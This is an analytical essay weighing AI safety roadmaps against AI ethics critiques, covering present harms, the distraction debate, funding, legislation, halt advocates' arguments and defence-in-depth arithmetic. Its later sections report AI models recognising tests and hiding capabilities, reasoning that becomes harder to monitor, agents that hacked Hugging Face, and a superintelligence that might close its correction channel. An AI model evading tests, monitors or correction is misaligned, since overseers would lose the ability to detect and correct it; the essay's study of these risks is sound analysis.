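The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, does not neglect present harms in favor of extreme risks. It gives 11 pages to environmental damage, 10 to loss of control, 9 to biological and chemical attacks, and 8 to bias. But page counts don't measure the quality of that coverage.

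The 2026 edition has no separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy or copyright, which filled 29 pages of the 2025 edition. Loss of control grew from about a tenth of the pages on risk to about a sixth. Bengio and colleagues did add a section on human autonomy, which covers AI companions, and reported early signs that employers want fewer junior staff in some occupations, such as writing. An ethicist can fairly object that they dropped the section on bias, but it would be wrong to say they write only about the future, because some of the "emerging risks" they cover have already caused documented harm.

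In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave present harms a paragraph of four sentences. They wrote that the choice between present and future harm is "not a question of either/or", because both often have similar causes and solutions. Their list of research areas has a one-sentence entry on methods to reduce bias and to reflect the values of the many populations AI will affect, though their request for a third of AI research budgets covers this work too.

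The claim that the same solutions address both kinds of harm is only partly right. Whistleblower protection and incident reports would help with both, but the authors ask for the closest scrutiny of "the few most powerful systems". A law that lets auditors inspect OpenAI would not help someone whose benefits claim was wrongly rejected by a county's old scoring software.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has the most concrete proposals on present harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that photorealistic AI videos of apparent child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. They also cite a finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes within a year. Their priorities include ways to remove "nudification" abilities from models so that users can't easily restore them. For mental health, they want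 tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to affirm a user's harmful beliefs) and cautious releases that resemble clinical trials. But none of the seven policy areas in their summary is about discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, the harms the ethicists mention most.

Chan and colleagues don't discuss discrimination in their main text, and they treat labour disruption as something that an intelligence explosion would bring forward. They do recommend that governments ensure citizens and civil society can detect, document and contest unlawful or harmful uses of AI, for example by giving them timely access to capable AI systems. This would also help people today. A tenants' group could use such a system to analyse a landlord's screening software, though access would help less if the group had no legal right to see the software or challenge its decisions.

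Whether attention to extreme risk really takes attention away from other harms is a separate question, which page counts can't answer.

### Who is responsible when AI does harm?

The *Science* paper uses just the kind of language that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors dislike. Bengio and colleagues describe future AI systems that gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form coalitions. These sentences present the systems as the ones acting and don't mention the people who build them.

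The complaint about shifted responsibility is fair as a criticism of the paper's style, but wrong about its policy. The paper's legal proposals would make frontier developers liable even for harm that foreseeably follows from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict. A company therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that its machine had done something unexpected.

This criticism has more force against the 2026 paper. Chan and colleagues use similar language about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and they ask for incident reports and auditors, but their main text contains no proposal on liability. A government can learn what went wrong from incident reports, but they don't compensate anyone.

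Alongside the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues published a companion report on AI agents that spreads responsibility across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. Data & Society's own researchers also want to spread it widely. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf (2024) argue that developers, deployers and regulators are all accountable for how a technology affects society. An ethicist might worry that a duty shared by so many will bind nobody. That depends on whether each of them has a duty that someone can enforce, which Bengio and colleagues leave to policymakers.

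The companion report also draws on leading developers' accounts of their own safety practices. These accounts are useful, but relying on them comes close to what Data & Society warned against in 2023, when it said the industry should not create its own benchmarks. The *Science* paper is less open to this objection because it calls for governments to set the risk thresholds, though it would accept companies' own commitments until then.

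### What does "safety" cover?

In the first Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues explain "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". A camera network that identified every protester without error and could not be hacked would be reliable and secure, but most ethicists would not call it safe for the protesters.

The research agenda partly addresses this criticism by including validation, which means checking whether a system meets the needs of its user, its developer or society. But those needs can conflict. Police may be satisfied with cameras for the same reason that protesters fear them, and measuring the cameras can't settle whose needs should count.

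Ethicists disagree about whether to keep the word "safety". In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety had to address the full spectrum of risk, from threats to humanity to threats against individuals and communities. Many people welcomed this, but Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director, was less pleased. He noted in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that the speech still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". Lazar and Nelson want to keep the word and widen the research behind it. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises their argument that researchers should study the risks of an AI system as part of the larger social and technical system around it.

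This approach is usually called "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf trace it to British researchers who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had bought machines that should have raised output. The machines themselves worked, but they did not suit how the miners were organised. They broke up the small teams in which the miners had worked and competed, and labour slowdowns cancelled out the gains.

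In a newer example, Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a tool that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. Its designers had thought mainly about doctors, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of handling the alerts and interpreting them for patients. The tool helped patients only because the staff invented new routines around it, which a test of the algorithm alone would not have shown.

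Chen and Metcalf's third example is harder for safety researchers because the safety measure itself did harm. OpenAI needed examples to train a filter that would stop an early chatbot from producing toxic text. It hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers had to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. This work reduced how much of the material users saw by exposing the workers to more of it. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend shared filters that remove abuse material from training data. These could prevent serious harm to children, but none of the priorities listed beside them concerns the people who may have to prepare the examples.

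Still, the two research traditions overlap more than one would expect from their disputes. Song and colleagues want researchers to study how AI interacts with social, economic and political structures, because tests of individual systems might miss the resulting harm. The 2026 paper mentions a study of people and machines together, which found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence on a ChatGPT forum almost six months before the press reported it.

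Some researchers have tried to combine the traditions. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped organise in November 2023 for safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. David Krueger, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, also helped write the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes extending safety research in this direction.

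### Example: a biased hiring system

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company, and an AI system shortlists 70 of the men (14%) and 30 of the women (6%). Under an American rule of thumb, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination, so the women's rate should be at least 11.2%.

A technical research agenda like the Singapore Consensus would begin with the specification, which means deciding exactly what the system should do. This is already difficult. Suppose the company's records classify 200 of the men and 100 of the women as qualified. The developer could shortlist equal shares of all applicants, or equal shares of the qualified ones:

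| Rule for 100 places | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Share of qualified men | Share of qualified women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares of all applicants | 50 | 50 | 25% | 50% |
| Equal shares of qualified applicants | 67 | 33 | 33% | 33% |

No shortlist satisfies both rules if everyone on it is qualified, as assumed in the table. Song and colleagues call disagreement over how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but suggest research into procedures that people accept for settling it, such as voting.

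Once someone has chosen a rule, the technical work is clearer. Auditors can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, developers can correct the training data or retrain the model, and a monitor can watch the results after release. If the company chooses the first rule and the new shortlist has 50 men and 50 women, the system passes its audit.

The managers then interview all 100 and hire eight men and two women. If the company trains the next version of the system on the people it hired, the old bias returns. The auditors made no mistake, but they examined only one part of the hiring process.

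Lazar and Nelson's approach would include the hiring managers from the start. Chen and Metcalf suggest three questions for doing this, the first of which is what systems surround the technology. In hiring, these systems include the interviews, the managers' habits and the records of which applicants were judged "qualified". Those records may simply preserve the opinions of earlier managers.

They also ask what problem the technology can solve. The hiring system saves the company time, but that doesn't mean it finds better staff. In a real case, US lawmakers tried in 2016 to reduce waste and fraud in Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, by requiring home-care aides paid through it to use an app that records their location and tasks. But much of an aide's work doesn't divide into tasks that an app can count, and many aides found the app a burden and felt watched,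 problems that more accurate software wouldn't have fixed.

Their last question is about power. An applicant usually can't refuse the system, learn why it rejected her or appeal. If many employers buy the same product, a single fault can exclude her from all of them. Possible remedies include giving applicants a right to an explanation and an appeal, enforcing employment law, and not using the system.

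The technical work is still necessary. Without measurement, nobody would know about the 14% and the 6%, and an appeals panel can't examine every rejection. Chen and Metcalf call technical fixes necessary and admit that their approach doesn't simplify policymakers' work. The reason to add their approach is that the harm happens to people, not to the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly concludes that even good tests of a model can't by themselves prevent harm when the model is used, and that the necessary expertise often lies outside the companies that build the models.

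Whether the roadmaps apply to this hiring system depends on its software. The safety reports and the Singapore Consensus concentrate on general-purpose AI. They would cover a system built on a chatbot's model, but a program that only ranks job applications would fall outside their main subject. The harm to the rejected women would be the same in either case. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues want to spare "small, predictable AI models" undue bureaucracy to protect low-risk uses, but such models can still discriminate.

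### Who had a say?

The complaint about missing voices is partly right about every roadmap, but it applies least to the safety reports. The 2025 panel had government nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, India and Brazil, among other countries. Dozens of civil society groups reviewed the two editions, but neither list of reviewers includes a trade union or an organisation of data workers. Kenya's nominee came from its technology ministry, and so represented the government rather than the people who labelled text for OpenAI.

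In a foreword to the 2026 report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. But the report lacks the 2025 edition's section on the gap between countries in AI research.

Of the fourteen people on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, one came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and none came from a union or a civil rights group. But Bengio and colleagues say that research on AI's effects should consider under-represented people, including an estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI. The intelligence explosion paper has the narrowest authorship, as all the universities that Chan and colleagues list are in the United States, Britain and Canada, although they suggest "broader stakeholder input" as a possible condition for continuing development.

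A mathematical estimate of the returns to research can be correct even if no data worker checked it. Representation matters more when authors decide which harms deserve research money, as they do in the Singapore Consensus, or how much risk is acceptable. Those decisions depend partly on values, and AI researchers have no special authority on values.

### May a document about extreme risk leave out the rest?

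A plan for pandemics needn't cover road accidents, and nobody would call the omission indifference to crash victims. A roadmap with a narrow subject is defensible in the same way, provided that it states the subject clearly and doesn't claim to cover more.

Chan and colleagues pass this test. They answer the question in their title, which is what happens if automated AI research triggers an intelligence explosion, and bias in today's hiring software has little to do with that question.

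The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the *Science* paper, because its title specifies "extreme" risks, but the title of the first version, from October 2023, referred to "AI Risks" in general. The paper also weakens this defence by saying that the world must address both present harms and extreme risks, and that its measures will help with both. Given that claim, it should have included more than one sentence on how to reduce bias.

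The titles of the Singapore documents refer to global priorities for AI safety research, but the documents openly exclude policy research, and people from only 11 and then 13 countries took part. In a concession that supports Lazar and Nelson, Bengio and colleagues write that the science on child safety and image-based abuse is "comparatively mature" and that the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Standards and adoption are largely institutional obstacles, which a technical agenda can identify but not remove.

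The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is the hardest case. It kept the title of the 2025 edition but covers a narrower subject. Bengio and colleagues explain the change in the introduction and a footnote. They reasonably argue that a scientific review is most useful where evidence is thin and experts disagree, and that researchers already know a good deal about bias. But governments don't always act on what researchers know, and a minister who reads only this report could conclude from its title that discrimination is no longer a safety problem. The narrower scope is easier to defend if the same ministers also receive the work of the UN panel, which is left to cover the broader harms.

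## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial also called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published the following year. Similar complaints accompanied the warnings of 2026. In September, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons. In November, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school said that doomsday hype was "stealing all the attention", according to Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate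 threats*.

The objection also applies to the roadmaps, although the *Nature* editorial predates the first one and Lennard was writing about technology executives. If talk of extinction does distract people from present harms, a roadmap on extreme risk adds to the distraction even when it includes a good chapter on bias.

### What would distraction look like?

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and colleagues, proposes a mechanism. People and institutions can attend to only so many things, and they take cues from each other about what matters. A warning from famous scientists could therefore pull a whole debate in one direction. What this predicts depends on which resource is scarce:

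- If it is public attention, people who read about extinction should worry less about present harms, and newspapers should cover those harms less.
- If it is money, grants for work on discrimination or labour should shrink, or grow less than they otherwise would.
- If it is political time, legislators should neglect present harms while they debate future ones.
- If it is research talent, scientists should move from ethics to safety.

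Learning about one danger of a technology could instead make people more alert to its other dangers. Or talk of extinction could draw attention away from problems unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues worried that it would distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

### Three experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the prediction about readers. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would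 not affect the answers.

In the first experiment, participants then rated only whether AI was capable of causing each kind of harm. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

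| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
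| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though only one clearly. The seventh, from the second experiment, is the best result for the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

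Hoes summed up the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. That wording is more accurate than the article's title, because the experiments can't rule out a small effect.

The experiments also can't detect an effect that builds up over years. By early 2024, the control group had lived through a year of warnings too, so the experiments measured only what five more headlines added. Participants could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislator who has time for one bill must choose. The participants were also members of the public, and their opinions are weak evidence of how funders, agencies or newsrooms behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how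 people humanise AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for institutions.

### What newspapers covered

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes both open letters. Existential risk featured in 7.2% of the articles, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone featured in 13%, almost twice the share for existential risk.

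The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and the AI model they used to sort the articles made mistakes. But if the press were obsessed with extinction, the sample would probably still show it. Lennard's complaint about data centres has more support, because environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, far fewer than existential risk did.

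These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether coverage of present harms fell after the warnings began. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that news media focus more on tangible social harms than the research literature does. One would expect the opposite if newsrooms were the most distracted. Neither study covers the warnings of September 2026, when the balance may have been different.

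### Is the distraction argument unsupported?

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises: talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist. They find little evidence for these premises. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported".

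They concede some trade-offs exist. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harm, but someone worried about extinction might think it does nothing to prevent that.

Much of their evidence comes from an informal analysis written in late 2023. It covered new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics researchers, grants to ethics organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism. Followers of prominent ethicists grew at least as fast after the extinction warnings as before. In a simple statistical model, a large rise in searches about extinction was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author admitted that the model was unrealistic and that each piece of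 evidence was weak.

These writers have a stake in the answer. The analyst worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction than to the ethicists. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and another, Carina Prunkl, later co-wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report. This doesn't discredit their reasoning, which readers can check for themselves. But the evidence shows only that present harms kept getting attention, not how much they would have got without the warnings. Without that comparison, it is fair to call both the critics' claim and a confident denial of it unsupported.

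### Did researchers move from ethics to safety?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the critics' strongest numbers. It used AI models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. The gap was wider at the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing, with 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

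The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled over those years, so safety research didn't displace ethics research. It might still have attracted people who would otherwise have studied discrimination. But talk of extinction is unlikely to explain most of the growth in safety research, because few safety papers are about anything close to extinction. Almost three quarters of them concern how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 out of 2,182 deal mainly with controlling AI systems, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Safety research grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, which could be due to the open letters, but could equally be due to the arrival of ChatGPT, which gave companies commercial reasons to study the same problems.

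Silva and Oduro have a better case about what the new field leaves out. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and none of the safety abstracts names Black communities. The omission has practical consequences. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem.

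Safety researchers may not come across such findings. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers and found that safety and ethics research form largely separate networks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found several research problems that both fields share, which makes the separation look wasteful. A safety researcher may ignore work on dialect bias for reasons other than a focus on extinction, but that doesn't help the people whose posts get blocked.

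### Who gets the money?

Funding for AI safety is growing fast. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public information and best guesses, estimates that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. Its estimates for all listed funders total roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Some of this money pays for work on cybersecurity or on AI's effects on young people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which doubts a central argument for extinction risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million.

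Figures on funding for work on present harms are less reliable. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post for grant seekers, reports half a billion dollars in funding from ten foundations for ethics, fairness and governance. That sum may cover several years. Almeida says the field has never had more money.

If these estimates are even roughly right, safety receives several times as much funding as ethics each year, and the gap is widening. An ethicist can reasonably object to that, but the gap doesn't show that safety has taken money from ethics. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If its safety grants displace anything, it could be one of the other causes rather than work on biased software. To show diversion, a critic would need to find funders who had cut their ethics grants to pay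 for safety. In 2023, at least, the Ford Foundation was still making new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and to DAIR, Gebru's institute.

### What did legislators pay attention to?

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of AI committees in 18 American states, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025. Of these reports, 61% mentioned discrimination. None mentioned the risk that AI might pursue goals of its own that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research sources used for comparison did. African governments' AI policies show a similar pattern. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that these policies give safety little attention and, when they do address it, focus overwhelmingly on near-term concerns.

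The state reports do neglect some present harms. Only about one in six discussed environmental damage or the concentration of power, and the committees treated bias mainly as a technical fault that a risk assessment could find. But enthusiasm for AI, rather than talk of extinction, crowded these subjects out. In every sector, the reports gave more space to AI's benefits than to its risks. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Similarly, the Trump administration dismantled its predecessor's AI rules because it saw them as barriers to innovation.

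President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both kinds of risk, addressing bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Narayanan, who had once argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, cited the order in 2025 when he said publicly that he had been wrong. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often helped each other politically, despite their reluctance to work together.

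The 2023 Bletchley Park summit is a counterexample. Most of its discussions of risk were about extreme dangers, and its British hosts defended this by saying that other forums already dealt with bias and misinformation. AI companies' safety frameworks are a clearer counterexample. Silva and Oduro point out that most of them list weapons, hacking and loss of control as reasons to hold back a model, but not discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. SB 53 makes such frameworks binding in California, so the law helps to entrench a list of dangers that omits most of the ethicists' concerns. Legislators can still protect people from discrimination through other laws, but a company's safety staff will spend their time on the dangers their framework lists.

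### How the signatories replied

Jan Brauner, who co-wrote the 2023 roadmap, and Alan Chan were among the volunteers who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* in August 2023, they answered the distraction charge by arguing that present and future harms both arise because nobody can reliably make AI do what its designers intend, and because competition rewards companies for releasing it too soon. One of their examples is a health system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were.

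They propose four measures against both kinds of harm: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social effects. In Lawfare, legal scholars similarly argue that serious harms of either kind require oversight at every stage from design to release.

Audits can help with both present harms and extinction risk, since they have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also test for dangerous capabilities. Monitoring computing power is less suited to both. Brauner and Chan mention the Dutch tax authority, whose software wrongly marked tens of thousands of families as possible fraudsters. Monitoring large data centres would not have helped those families, because such software needs little computing power. Brauner and Chan accept that work on the two problems "sometimes differs".

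Other signatories were less conciliatory. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark as saying in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter", and Hinton as calling digital intelligence that replaces humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both men were ranking the dangers by severity, which is different from saying that governments should ignore the smaller one. Still, people who work on discrimination understandably took the remarks as a request to wait.

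### Does scarcity still force a choice?

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous, but argues that policymakers and researchers have limited resources and should spend most of them on more urgent harms. This argument doesn't depend on showing that talk of extinction distracts anyone. Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors.

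That conclusion holds only if there is plenty of time. The commentary said in July 2025 that general intelligence seemed remote, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That assessment looks much weaker now that Anthropic reports leaving much of its research largely to AI. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, but governments can no longer assume they have time to deal with present harms first.

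The argument about scarcity still holds. Suppose a regulator has ten auditors and must divide them between the leading AI companies and the landlords and employers who screen people with cheap software. The best division depends on how likely and how severe each harm is, and on how much one more auditor would reduce it. The signatories and the ethicists would divide the auditors very differently, mainly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Hiring ten more would ease the tradeoff, and both groups have reason to ask for them.

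## Can gradual safety research and regulation be enough?

Halt advocates doubt that any number of auditors would be enough, because they think research and regulation improve by trial and error and superintelligence may not leave room for an error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this in the *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He was responding to the pause letter, and he thought six months was far too short. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long.

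In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, which organises protests, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, campaign for much the same reasons.

Yudkowsky also complained in TIME that there was no plan, but he wrote that about seven months before the first roadmap, so the complaint can't apply to Bengio and colleagues, who did offer one. The two camps are also on fairly good terms. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list Bengio among the people who praised the book. But their argument about trial and error applies to any roadmap that relies on it.

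### Why trial and error might not work

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.
2. Methods that work on weaker AI may fail on much stronger AI.
3. The first serious failure may be irreversible.
4. Measures that improve by trial and error therefore can't be enough.

*Resources for Chapter 10*, an online supplement to the book, defines aligning a superintelligence as getting useful work out of it reliably and without a catastrophe. In MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger and colleagues explain why they think nobody is close to doing this. Developers adjust a network until its behaviour scores well rather than writing goals into it, and they can observe the behaviour but not the goals behind it. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide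 to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI could likewise acquire goals that match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it has more options.

Bensinger and colleagues also argue that many of these problems don't arise in systems too weak to do serious harm, so developers can't use those systems to practise solving them. They write that giving someone power in a board game, when that person knows you are watching, won't show you whether they would abuse great power.

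Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that people would have to succeed on the "first really critical try", since nobody would be left to learn from a failure. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares the problem to that of space probes, which engineers can send software updates after launch only while the antenna works. One reader of the post mentions a Viking spacecraft that engineers lost as soon as they lost their only channel for sending corrections. A superintelligence that did not want to be corrected might close such a channel on purpose.

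The fourth step is stronger than the others justify. If methods may fail and the failure may be irreversible, it follows only that gradual measures may not be enough. Halt advocates conclude that such measures can't be enough because they estimate these probabilities as very high. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

### What the argument implies for the roadmaps' measures

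Bengio and colleagues concede much of this in their *Science* paper, writing that some problems may need leaps of progress and that they "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time". The table compares their main measures with the halt advocates' objection and with the paper's own statements.

| Measure | Objection | What Bengio and colleagues write |
| --- | --- | --- |
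| A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Money can't buy a practice run with superintelligence | More research may reduce the risk, but success in time is uncertain |
| Evaluations | A system may behave well only while people test it | Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but can't reliably rule them out |
| Incident reports | They come after the failure | Efforts to reduce risk must come before it |
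| Rules triggered by capabilities | Someone has to notice the capability in time | Developers often discover capabilities only after release |

The objection applies less well to two other measures in the paper: safety cases and the power to halt development until adequate protections are ready. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, no honest developer could argue that one was safe enough, and a strict regulator would refuse permission. Bengio and colleagues also write that "extreme governance measures" would be needed if safety remained too difficult, which, taken literally, is a conditional halt.

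MIRI also wants governments to be able to stop AI development. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible futures and urges American officials to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities. MIRI considers the risk unacceptable in every future except the one in which countries build an "off switch" and then halt. MIRI and the scientists behind the roadmaps disagree about whether governments should wait for a warning sign before halting, and halt advocates doubt that a regulator under commercial and military pressure would keep to a strict standard.

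The objection has more force against the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, because the faster AI improves, the less time people have to learn from mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on the pace of improvement, but only as an option for governments to consider. The objection has little force against the Singapore Consensus or the safety reports, because nobody presented that research agenda or those evidence reviews as sufficient.

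### Defence in depth, with numbers

The main technical reply to the halt advocates is that no single safeguard has to be perfect. This is the idea behind defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues favour in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Suppose a company tests a model before release, monitors what it does afterwards, and restricts what it can access, and that each safeguard misses 10% of serious failures. If the misses are independent, all three safeguards miss only 0.1% of serious failures (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

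If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all three, the share of failures that get through becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%. That is roughly 50 times the earlier share, although each safeguard looks almost as good as before when examined alone.

| Safeguards | Chance that one cause defeats them all | Failures that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three, each missing 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
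| Three, each missing 10% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Four, each missing 10% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three, each missing 10% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Three, each missing 50% | 5% | 16.9% |

Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality hardly helps, but cutting from 5% to 1% the chance that a common cause defeats them all helps a great deal. The last row quantifies the halt advocates' second step. A safeguard that misses 10% of failures in today's models might miss half in a much stronger one.

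All these figures are for a single failure. If a model had 20 serious failures in a year, and the common cause had an independent 5% chance of occurring each time, the chance that at least one failure got through would be about 65%. That is bad but tolerable for today's AI, since companies can usually repair the damage, but halt advocates are thinking of a system for which even one such failure would be unacceptable.

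Common causes of failure are a practical concern. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how this could affect several layers of protection at once. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that if it had, other measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. But the company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence about both capabilities and alignment, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Its confidence also rests partly on experience with earlier models,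 which halt advocates distrust as a guide to newer ones.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. Companies check models partly by reading the reasoning that models write before answering. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, all safeguards that depend on reading this reasoning will get worse together.

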